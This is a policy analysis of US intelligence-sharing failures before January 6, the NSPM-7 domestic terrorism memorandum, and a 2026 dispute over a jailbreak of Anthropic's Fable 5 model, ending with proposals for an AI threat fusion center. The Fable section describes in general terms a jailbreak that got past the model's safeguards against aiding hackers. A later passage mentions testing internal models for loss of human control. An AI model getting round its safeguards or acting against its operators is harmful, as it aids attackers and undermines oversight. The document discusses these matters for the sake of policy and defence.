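On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Joe Biden's election victory. They assaulted at least 174 police officers and delayed the certification for hours.

Washington's fusion center, the National Capital Region Threat Intelligence Consortium, is part of the city's emergency management agency. On 19 December, Trump invited supporters to a protest on 6 January with the words "Be there, will be wild!" The House January 6th Committee's *Government Agency Preparation for and Response to January 6th* reports that an analyst at the center then saw a tenfold rise in violent online rhetoric against Congress and the police. The analyst also noticed that violent right-wing groups were coordinating with each other for the first time.

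*Planned in Plain Sight*, a 2023 report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, uses internal emails to reconstruct what the center sent to federal agencies and what those agencies were writing at the time.

| Date | Washington's fusion center | The FBI and Homeland Security |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December | Sends Homeland Security's intelligence office posts about threats to Congress and bringing guns into the city | An analyst in that office briefs a senior colleague on posts that the analyst considers a credible threat |
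| 28 December | Sends the FBI, Homeland Security and the Capitol Police a post urging people to bring body armour | The FBI has just created a tag, "CERTUNREST", to track reports about the certification |
| 29 December | Sends the FBI, the Capitol Police and others a post from a neo-Nazi-affiliated channel urging supporters to march into the Capitol | The FBI's Washington office writes that it has identified no specific threats |
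| 4 January | Briefs fusion centers across the country | The same FBI office reports no "specific and credible threat" and expects a smaller crowd than at earlier protests |
| 5 January | Alerts federal and local police to a website collecting politicians' addresses and routes | Two FBI field offices outside Washington send out brief reports in the evening |
| 6 January | | At 8:57 am a Homeland Security watch officer writes that there is "no indication of civil disobedience" |

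Donell Harvin, who ran the center, called Sena early on 2 January. Sena recalled him saying that the hair on the back of his neck was standing up. Harvin wanted other centers to help find out whether the threat was larger than his own staff could see. Sena invited all 80 centers to a conference call on 4 January, and about 300 people joined. Harvin's staff described what they had found and asked for specific kinds of information, and some other centers said they were seeing worrying posts too. About 32 centers then joined an online room on the Homeland Security Information Network to share reports as events unfolded. Several other centers had also issued warnings, according to Gizmodo's account of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

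The national call shows what a network of centers can do. It took two days to arrange, needed no new law, and also reached people in Washington. Homeland Security staff texted Sena that they were on the line, but he never learned who, if anyone, had joined from the FBI.

### Who acted and who did not

The city government acted on the warning. On 30 December the head of the city's emergency agency briefed Mayor Muriel Bowser, with the incoming police chief, Robert Contee, in the room. The next day Bowser asked the National Guard for help. Contee cancelled his officers' days off and arranged for police from two Maryland counties to stand by. But the city was mainly preparing for trouble on its own streets, and it did not control security at the Capitol. The Guard troops were to direct traffic, unarmed, to free police officers for other work.

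The Capitol Police did have that responsibility, and they had their own warning. On 3 January their intelligence unit wrote that "Congress itself is the target". An official from the unit repeated this to senior commanders the next day, but the chief, Steven Sund, was not there. Sund put more than 1,200 officers on duty but did not cancel days off. He and the other members of the Capitol's security board agreed that the intelligence did not justify a request for the National Guard. Sund later said that one of them had objected to the "optics" of asking for troops, but that official remembered the conversation differently.

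The unit was also poorly placed to press its case. *Insurrection's Eve*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that in the days before the attack, managers had assigned about a quarter of the unit's analysts to research past assassinations and vandalism. On the afternoon of 5 January, the whole staff attended a two-hour training session.

Contee and Sund had access to much of the same material. One difference was that Contee heard it in person from an agency under the same mayor, at a meeting held to decide what to do. The Capitol Police received the fusion center's emails among many others, and the conclusion of the force's own unit did not reach its leaders in the same form.

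### What the federal agencies issued

The Capitol Police and other forces expected a formal warning to come from the FBI and Homeland Security, usually as a joint bulletin. The two agencies write joint assessments for events such as the Super Bowl. NPR's *Why didn’t the FBI and DHS produce a threat report* reported soon after the attack that both agencies had confirmed they wrote none for 6 January.

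The FBI issued only two documents about 6 January. At 6:57 pm on 5 January, its New Orleans office reported that a militia group was setting up an armed "Quick Reaction Force" in Virginia. The bureau had known about this since roughly 3 January. At 7:37 pm, its Norfolk office reported online calls to arrive "ready for war", along with a map of the Capitol's tunnels. Neither office assessed how serious the threat was. The Norfolk office asked agencies to consult the FBI before acting on its report, which left them one night to do so.

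The Norfolk report went to a mailing list that Contee said nobody monitored around the clock. A Capitol Police officer assigned to the FBI's task force received it, but neither Sund nor the FBI director saw it before the attack. Homeland Security's intelligence office published nothing specific to 6 January, though it had issued 15 reports over the previous year on general threats around the country.

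So the Washington center's warning succeeded at collection, sharing, combination and judgement, but failed at delivery and action. Judgement also failed at the two federal agencies, where officials read the threats but did not think that, taken together, they were significant.

### Why the threats did not add up

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee found that the FBI had assessed threats one at a time and dismissed each as not credible. Each dismissal can be reasonable even when the overall conclusion is wrong. If agents think each of 20 independent threats has a 5% chance of being serious, the chance that at least one is serious is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Online threats often copy one another, so the real figure would be lower, but nobody can estimate it by looking at one post at a time. The FBI had created its tag in December to see all the reports together.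 According to the House committee, nobody began monitoring them that way until 5 January.

Officials also relied too much on recent experience. Trump's supporters had clashed with counter-protesters in Washington the previous November and December, so federal agencies prepared for more street fights. By 5 January there were signs that some left-wing groups were telling their members to stay home. Harvin told MSNBC that federal planners were concentrating on the inauguration two weeks later, and that 6 January was "a footnote" in their meetings.

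Some staff misunderstood their own rules. The head of intelligence at the FBI's Washington office confused the standard for investigating a tip with the lower standard for passing it to another agency. Homeland Security analysts saw posts about storming the Capitol but thought they could not report posts that might be exaggeration, although their guidelines told them to report anything that showed a risk of violence. They were also nervous because critics had accused their office of collecting too much information on Americans during the racial justice protests of 2020. The Senate staff described a "pendulum swing" towards caution. FBI agents had misread "the wall" in the same cautious way before 2001.

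Other causes were more mundane. The FBI's contract for software that searched social media ran out on 31 December, and its staff had little time to learn the replacement. Homeland Security did not designate the certification a special security event, a status that would have put the Secret Service in charge of planning. Defense officials thought the Justice Department was leading the preparations, but Justice officials said nobody was leading them.

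The Washington center had weaknesses too. Neither the FBI nor Homeland Security had full-time staff there. Its "all hazards" mission gave it a broad view, but because it belonged to an emergency agency, it lacked the identification number that police agencies need to receive criminal records. Sena said that other centers had information they wanted to send Harvin but could not.

The FBI said in its defence that nobody had given it a specific, credible plan. Sena agreed that no one had announced a plan to bomb the Capitol, but he thought there was enough to believe that something would happen. Agents also had some reason to be sceptical, because some of the tips were absurd. On 3 January, for example, a caller told the FBI about a $350,000 reward for killing senators and a friend who had a container of stolen assault rifles and two anti-aircraft missiles.

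This is a good defence against the charge that they should have predicted the attack. It doesn't explain why they wrote no assessment, since they could have described the threat as uncertain. Even the Justice Department's leaders had received a summary on 4 January that mentioned calls to invade the Capitol.

Politics has affected how people assign the blame. The House committee concentrated on Trump's conduct. In *What the Jan. 6 Committee Report Left Out* (Harvin, 2023), the former head of the Washington center complained that the committee had not held federal security officials to account. He had an interest in saying so, because his center had given warnings. The Senate staff worked for Democrats, but their report relies heavily on dated emails, which are harder to dismiss than later recollections. Lawfare's *A New Senate Report Undermines FBI Excuses About Jan. 6* judged the Senate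 report more critical of the two agencies than earlier inquiries.

### The 2025 memorandum on domestic terrorism

In September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a prominent conservative activist. On 22 September Trump signed an order designating antifa, a loose movement of militant anti-fascists, as a domestic terrorist organization. Three days later he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which covers domestic terrorism and organized political violence more broadly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025) says the memorandum puts the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces in charge of coordinating the strategy. The policy reaches city police departments directly through their detectives on those task forces.

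The administration is responding to a real problem. The White House's memorandum, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), cites Kirk's murder and says that political violence has "dramatically increased in recent years". According to the summary in the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*, the administration believes that the recent violence is an organized campaign to silence opponents rather than a series of isolated incidents, and that it calls for a new law enforcement strategy.

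Much of the disagreement depends on that claim. Police have good reason to look for leaders and funders if an organization is planning attacks. But if most attackers act alone, a search for a network behind them will mainly find people who share some of their opinions.

Critics think the second is happening. Jindia and Benavidez (2026), in *Enemies of the State*, a report for the advocacy group Free Press, concede that the memorandum gives the government no new powers. They argue that it steers existing ones towards protesters and civil society, treats ordinary activities such as texting friends as evidence of serious crimes, and sets no standards for when to use it. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) raised similar objections on behalf of charities and their donors. Talking Points Memo's *Civil Liberties Groups From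 Across Political Spectrum Denounce Trump's NSPM-7* (2026) reports that the opposition extends beyond the left.

About a month after the order on antifa, the Southeast Florida Fusion Center, part of the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office, sent out a confidential bulletin that shows the policy's effect on fusion centers. The bulletin's sources included right-wing social media accounts, according to *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, 2026). The center called the National Lawyers Guild, a left-leaning legal group, antifa's "legal representative", and warned about self-published magazines as a recruiting tool and protesters' inflatable animal costumes as propaganda.

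None of this would help an officer recognize a planned attack. Before 2012, Homeland Security's reviewers cancelled a similar draft about a reading list, but they do not control what a center publishes under its own name. Brendan McQuade, a professor who studies fusion centers, told Sledge that the center was responding to incentives set by the president. A White House spokesperson answered that the memorandum concerns people and groups engaged in organized political violence.

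The bulletin is one document from one center, so it is weak evidence of how common such material is. It does fit Patel's October 2026 argument about the use of local police against the administration's opponents. A month earlier, *Trump Administration Linking Its Domestic Enemies to Foreign Terrorists* (Patel, 2026) warned that false claims of foreign ties could let the government use tools against Americans that were meant for groups like the Islamic State. Even a weak foreign link could also bring an American group within the NCTC's main mission.

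The memorandum is awkwardly similar to the lessons many people drew from January 6. The Senate's Democratic staff wanted the FBI and Homeland Security to make better use of social media and to weigh threats together, including those that are not credible on their own. An administration that sees antifa as an organized threat could ask for the same thing. The Senate staff also called for constitutional safeguards, but those safeguards depend heavily on who decides which groups are dangerous.

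### Homeland Security's intelligence office

The department's intelligence office is the fusion centers' main federal partner, and its approach to domestic threats has changed several times. It was cautious before 6 January, then created a branch for domestic terrorism in 2021. In 2025, police groups opposed the plan to cut its staff deeply. Cuts would be hard to reverse quickly in the field. Sena told the House committee that replacing an officer who left a center had sometimes taken two or three years.

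The department has meanwhile found another way to send information to local police. *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (Kelly, Aslam and Kenin, 2026), an NPR item from September 2026, reported that the department's Predictive Intelligence Unit was sending it. Prediction is attractive because police would rather stop an attack than investigate one. But if the unit tries to predict which individuals will become violent, most of the people it identifies will probably be harmless, for the same reason that most tips are false alarms. Officers who receive a name from the unit may not know how weak the evidence is.

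### More reports and fewer specialists

The wider missions produced many more reports, which sometimes crowded out the important ones. Before the 2020 election, the number of threats that social media companies reported to Sena's center quadrupled, and some of his staff were close to breaking down. In early November he asked the companies to send the threats to the FBI's national tip center instead. One of his analysts later told him that they had "lost visibility". The fusion center best informed about online threats therefore stopped seeing most of them about six weeks before Trump's tweet. Homeland Security's intelligence office published about 1,100 reports a year from open sources between 2018 and 2021, but none about January 6.

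The centers' expertise did not keep up with their wider missions. On the national call, Harvin's staff named the groups they were worried about, and some of the other centers had never heard of them. Those centers could forward a post containing the word "Capitol" without being able to judge whether its author belonged to a group that had carried out threats before.

Some partners also pulled back. In a 2021 survey, some centers reported almost no contact with their local FBI office. Social media companies had asked the FBI to tell them which of their tips proved useful, as Sena's center had done, and this was the only request on their list that the FBI did not meet. San Francisco's police left the FBI's task force in 2017, and Portland, Oregon, voted to leave its own in 2019, both after disputes over surveillance and civil rights. NSPM-7 gives those task forces a more political job, so other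 cities may leave too, and the FBI would then hear less from the officers who know those cities best.

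## How the US government handles AI warnings in 2026, and proposals for an AI fusion center

In June 2026 the US government limited the release of a frontier AI model for the first time. It acted on a warning that the head of Amazon had given the Treasury secretary by phone the day before. Several federal offices now handle information about AI threats, but none of them combines what developers, civilian testers and intelligence agencies know. The proposals for an AI fusion center are meant to fill that gap.

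### The dispute over Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a group of organizations Anthropic had chosen to find and repair software flaws with the model.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's strongest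 models.

The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. At 5:21 pm the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposing export controls. These controls usually restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, but they can also apply to foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic needed government approval before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had taken both models offline for everyone.

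Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called for a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The company said that the letter had not explained the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

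Officials described a much worse problem, claiming that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

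The two sides also disagreed about what Anthropic was supposed to do before the release. Administration officials told Axios that the company had failed to "honor" an executive order on AI that Trump signed on 2 June (*They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models early. Anthropic released its models a week after the order, so it probably had no finished procedure to follow.

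### What the two sides did not share

| Information | Who had it | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence behind the order | The administration | Anthropic, which says it had to work out which report the order was based on |
| A suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos | The White House | Anthropic, which says nobody raised it during the talks about the jailbreak |
| The names of about 50 more organizations due to get Mythos | Anthropic | Officials, who had approved a list of 111 and heard about the additions later |
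| A full comparison with weaker models | Anthropic | The public until 30 June, although the company had made the basic argument to officials on 12 June |
| What the government wanted Anthropic to change | The government and Anthropic | OpenAI, which was waiting to release a model of its own |

The suspicion about China may explain why the two sides did not address each other's concerns. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the suspicion was part of the reason for the controls. One of the organizations on Anthropic's longer list was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials thought had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that, some weeks before the dispute, Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request.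 According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If officials were partly reacting to all this, Anthropic could prove that the jailbreak was trivial and still not address their main worry.

The public evidence on the jailbreak itself favours Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model the company tried could do the same, including some of its own older models and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and cybersecurity experts told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026),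 a US official said the government had run its own tests, but the official gave no results.

Unlike the Phoenix memo of 2001, Amazon's finding reached a cabinet secretary within days of Fable's release. The weak step this time was judgement, because no office had considered Amazon's report together with the NSA's concerns and Anthropic's knowledge of other models before the government acted. According to public accounts, the government and the company began reviewing the technical evidence together only after the order.

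### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. According to the official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, and the NSA decided its changes were not good enough and asked for more.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company said the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but would also block more harmless requests from programmers. On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards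 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, so other developers cannot tell what standard their models have to meet. OpenAI had to hold back GPT-5.6 during the talks without knowing what was being discussed. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that when the government allowed a limited preview, OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

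Anthropic proposed a common way to score jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it

If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. With a shared scale, both sides would have known which tests to run, though the scale itself would not have settled whether Anthropic's account was right.

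The legal basis for the government's action is also uncertain. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the export control letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers Congress had not designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet.

### The channels in place

Federal agencies have several other ways to exchange information about AI with companies, most of them new.

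| Channel | What it carries | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | Access to new models for government testers | In use, voluntary |
| Early review under Executive Order 14409 | Access to models with advanced hacking abilities | Voluntary, with a design deadline of 1 August 2026 |
| Partnerships under the national security memorandum NSPM-11 | Help for developers in protecting their technology, which may include threat intelligence | Voluntary, with a deadline of 3 October 2026 |
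| Gold Eagle | Reports of software flaws and ways to fix them | Operating since July 2026 |
| AI-ISAC | Threat information for companies that run critical infrastructure | Planned |
| The "Super Intelligence Force" | Advice to the president on AI policy | Report due by early February 2027 |

CAISI's agreements are the oldest of these. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave CAISI's parent agency access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both before and after release. They did not require anyone to publish the results and did not cover every frontier developer. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them see its threat reports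 before publication.

The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up the early review. The NSA's director uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government can choose together. A model that was dangerous only because it could provide information about biological viruses would not be covered.

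The order also says it does not authorize requiring a licence before a model's release. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a different power to require a licence for foreign users of Fable and Mythos. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that this turned voluntary review into required oversight. The administration called the controls "a last resort" after a warning from a trusted partner. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for review must now consider what the government might do with the results.

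The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed on 5 June and deals mostly with the government's own use of AI. One provision directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI, including from rivals that copy a model's abilities through its answers. These partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence with the companies, helping them vet their staff and testing their systems' defences with them, so an agency could comply without sharing any intelligence.

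Another part of the memorandum could make sharing harder. It tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off an AI system the military depends on. Agencies can make exceptions of up to a year, and the memorandum lists threat intelligence sharing as a possible reason. So a company in a dispute with the Pentagon might keep exchanging warnings with it, but only under a temporary waiver. The privacy group EPIC objects to the memorandum on other grounds. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum merely "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

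### Gold Eagle

The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July as the clearinghouse that the executive order had called for. AI models can now find software flaws faster than companies can fix them, and several people may report the same flaw to different agencies. Gold Eagle is meant to collect these reports, check them and decide which fixes are most urgent. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that Gold Eagle was already operating as part of the Treasury Department, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security.

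In August the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, released a tool for reporting software flaws. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), the tool looks for duplicate reports and helps confirm that a flaw is real. Fusion centers also have a problem with duplicate tips, but software flaws are easier to deal with because an engineer can test whether one exists, which isn't possible with a stranger's intentions.

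Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration launched it without saying which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought that the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organizations choose what to fix first. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, the program's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to report what they find.

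### Where a report of misuse would go

Suppose a developer notices a customer asking, over several weeks, how to make a virus spread more easily between people. The customer may be a vaccine researcher. None of the channels in the table is an obvious place to report this. Gold Eagle handles software flaws, and CAISI tests models but does not investigate their users. The partnerships under NSPM-11 are mainly meant to protect the developer's own technology. The developer could call the FBI, but the agent who took the call might not know whether an intelligence agency had seen the same customer elsewhere.

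The AI-ISAC would probably not take the report either. An ISAC, or Information Sharing and Analysis Center, is an industry body through which companies warn each other about security threats. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to serve companies that run critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. It could warn a power company that hackers had found a way to trick its AI software, but it would be less suited to handling secret intelligence about a biological weapon.

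The law also protects some reports better than others. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from certain lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share signs of a cyberattack with each other or the government, and it limits how regulators can use what they send. A report of a jailbreak that helps people break into networks might qualify, but a report of a user asking about a biological virus would not. The act's original term ended in September 2025, and Congress let it lapse for several weeks. It has since depended on temporary extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026, so companies are unlikely to build a long-term reporting system around it.

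### The October task force

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". A few days earlier, the heads of the leading AI companies had met him at the White House, and he said they had signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads the task force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. But *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names two heads, Clayton and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and Sacks are also members.

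The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It could recommend a fusion center, but it is not one. Its members are senior officials with other jobs, and its announced task is to advise on policy, which does not require analysts to examine daily reports.

The task force's leadership may worry companies. The FTC enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, so a developer that reported a dangerous fault in its product to the task force would also be telling a regulator that could take it to court. Clayton's role is also unusual because, as DiMolfetta noted, an intelligence chief would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

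CISA is missing from the public plans for the task force, although it helps run Gold Eagle and has long worked with the companies that operate power grids, hospitals and water systems. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said the task force could struggle to work with those companies without CISA. The agency's absence would matter most when the task force delivers warnings, since a water utility is more likely to act on a warning from an agency it already knows.

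### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

Hersman thinks the government has focused too much on hacking and should prepare for the next danger, which she expects to be biological. Cyberattacks are common, so defenders know roughly what misuse looks like and already have places to report it. Biological attacks are rare, companies have no established way to exchange information about them with the government, and much of what the government knows about hostile weapons programs is highly classified. Her proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would therefore start with biology and later expand to other weapons of mass destruction, then to other threats.

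Under her plan, information would move both ways between the developer and the center. In the case of the customer with questions about a virus, the developer would send the center the suspicious prompts, the model's answers and the pattern of use, but no identifiable user logs or trade secrets. Analysts with security clearances would compare this material with secret intelligence on groups seeking such weapons. If they found a match, they could tell the developer what to look for, using a tear line to remove the source. The developer could then adjust its safeguards, and other companies could check whether they had seen anything similar.

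The center would also test models using classified knowledge of real weapons programs, which companies cannot do alone. A developer may know that its model answers hard questions about viruses but not whether those answers would solve a problem that is delaying a particular foreign program. The center could advise on whether publishing a piece of research would help an attacker more than a defender.

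Much of Hersman's proposal addresses the reasons companies might not take part. She would bar the government from using what they share to punish them through regulation or prosecution, and would protect companies that participate in good faith from some lawsuits. The center would have no role in collecting foreign intelligence or enforcing domestic law. Companies would help govern it, so they could object if they sent in reports and got nothing back.

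Existing law can also discourage companies from sharing warnings. Export rules meant to prevent the spread of weapons forbid sharing certain technical information, so a developer that discovers its model can help with a weapon may risk prosecution if it describes the problem to the wrong person. Staying silent is safer, as it was for officials before 2001. Competing companies that pool information may also face antitrust complaints. Hersman suggests that the center could combine anonymized data itself so that companies would not exchange it directly, but she accepts that Congress may have to change the export rules.

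Security clearances would limit who could take part, because they take a long time to get and go only to US citizens, while many AI researchers are foreign. Hersman proposes clearing a small core of company experts and giving others access to a single briefing when necessary. Government and industry would share the costs and lend each other staff. Allies could cooperate through their own institutes, because a fully joint center would take too long to negotiate.

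She wanted the government to begin this work during the 120 days that NSPM-11 allowed for setting up partnerships, and to test the arrangements in exercises with the companies. The memorandum did not call for a permanent center, and each of its partnerships could follow different rules. She also argued that a practical arrangement soon was better than an ideal one too late. That may conflict with her requirement that confidentiality and antitrust agreements be in place before the center opens.

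### ODNI as the hub

*After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino's proposal for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, would build on existing offices. It dates from before the June dispute, when the White House was still considering how to respond to an earlier version of Mythos. The proposal would make ODNI the "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks. ODNI would bring together classified intelligence, while CAISI would handle company reports and independent test results. ODNI would then send warnings to CISA, the officials in charge of AI at each federal agency, and industry.

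This division of work uses each office's strengths, since companies can talk more easily to a civilian testing body than to an intelligence agency. But a developer's report must pass through two offices before anyone can compare it with the secret intelligence that might explain it. ODNI would also take on this work after losing about half its staff since early 2025.

Rosen and Covino pay more attention than Hersman to what should happen after a warning. They want ODNI to list measurable signs that AI abilities, including those of foreign systems, are approaching a dangerous level. Each sign would be tied in advance to a response, such as tighter export controls or more spending on automated defences. The 9/11 Commission found that nobody had drawn up such a list for aircraft used as weapons. Agreeing on the responses beforehand might also have spared Anthropic a 90-minute deadline. But a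 fixed trigger depends on a reliable test, and a company has a reason to avoid the test if it knows a bad result will restrict its exports.

Their proposal also covers models used inside companies. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, but existing testing agreements appear to cover only models on their way to release. Under the proposal, CAISI would negotiate access to internal models and test them for loss of human control. This would help detect models that act against their operators' intentions. Hersman's center is less suited to detecting this threat because it focuses on hostile people.

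They propose a reserve of experts with security clearances and a council that could call on them quickly in an emergency. NSPM-11 later ordered agencies to start work on a reserve of AI experts from outside government. Rosen and Covino also want Congress to establish CAISI in law and give it at least $84 million a year.

### Threat assessment and intelligence for companies

Philip Zelikow, who directed the 9/11 Commission's staff, co-wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a 2024 Hoover Institution paper, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny. The paper argues that governments need their own assessments of what hostile users could do with the most capable models, and that they should work on these with allies and begin before an attack. Companies can test for dangers they know about, but they lack secret intelligence about what hostile states are trying to build.

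Zelikow and his co-authors are mainly concerned with the judgement step. A center could collect every report the companies have and still miss a threat if nobody had thought through how an enemy might use AI, which is close to what the 9/11 Commission called a failure of imagination. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar, one of the co-authors, will become its first chief global affairs officer, so he will represent a company that the government would be assessing.

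Two other think tanks make narrower recommendations, which Hersman summarises. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, argues for giving national security intelligence to frontier developers. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls for the government to exchange more information with the AI industry. Neither idea requires a new center. An intelligence agency could soon brief a few company employees with clearances, although someone would still have to decide which companies qualified and what the employees could tell their colleagues.

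### The case for using what exists

Some of this work could go to ISACs. Banks, electricity companies and other industries have used them for years, and their members already know each other. ISACs do not need a new law or a secure building. Many useful warnings are unclassified and can be shared on an ordinary conference call, as happened before 6 January.

Hersman replies that ISACs deal with cybersecurity incidents and software flaws and cannot handle classified threats. She would keep them and have her proposed center work closely with them. Her objection is strong for biological weapons, where the most important evidence may be secret, but weaker for hacking, where companies see most of the attacks themselves and can describe them to each other without revealing a source.

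Expanding CAISI is another option. It already has agreements with developers and the technical staff to evaluate models, and it helped resolve the June dispute. But any weakness a developer reported to CAISI would go to part of the Commerce Department, which issued the export controls and forced two products offline within hours. CAISI would need a rule against punitive use of shared information as much as a new center would, and developers would find that rule harder to believe coming from CAISI.

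### Fears of concentrated power

The 9/11 Commission worried that its proposed center might concentrate too much power. That concern applies even more to an AI center, which would hold confidential information about some of the world's most valuable companies, and possibly about what their customers ask. If ODNI ran it under the present arrangements, Clayton would oversee the center's warnings, help set AI policy and advise the president on what to do about the companies concerned. An official with all three jobs could present a policy preference as an intelligence judgement, and outsiders would struggle to check this because the evidence would be secret.

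Hersman's proposals for shared governance and a ban on punitive use would reduce this danger but create others. If the ban were too broad, a company could avoid responsibility for serious negligence by reporting it to the center first. Companies that helped run the center could try to soften warnings about their own models or use the center against each other. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Nothing shows that Jassy acted in bad faith, but a center would regularly receive reports from companies that stood to gain if a rival lost its product for three weeks.

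Putting so much sensitive material in one place would also attract spies. The Congressional Research Service warned that hackers might target the model details and threat data that agencies collect under the June order. Intruders had already gotten into the Homeland Security Information Network that May, and a center with details of how to defeat several companies' safeguards would be a more valuable target. Leaving the information with separate companies and agencies makes a single theft less damaging, but it also raises the chance that officials will again have to decide in an afternoon with only part of the evidence.

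## Which lessons carry over to AI threats

Each post-9/11 mechanism relied on a condition that existed before Congress acted. For example, much of the evidence about al-Qaeda was already in government files, and the plotters had names and had to cross borders. Only some of these conditions hold for AI threats.

| Mechanism | What it relied on | Do AI threats meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate to share | The holders of the information answer to the government | Federal agencies do; companies mostly do not |
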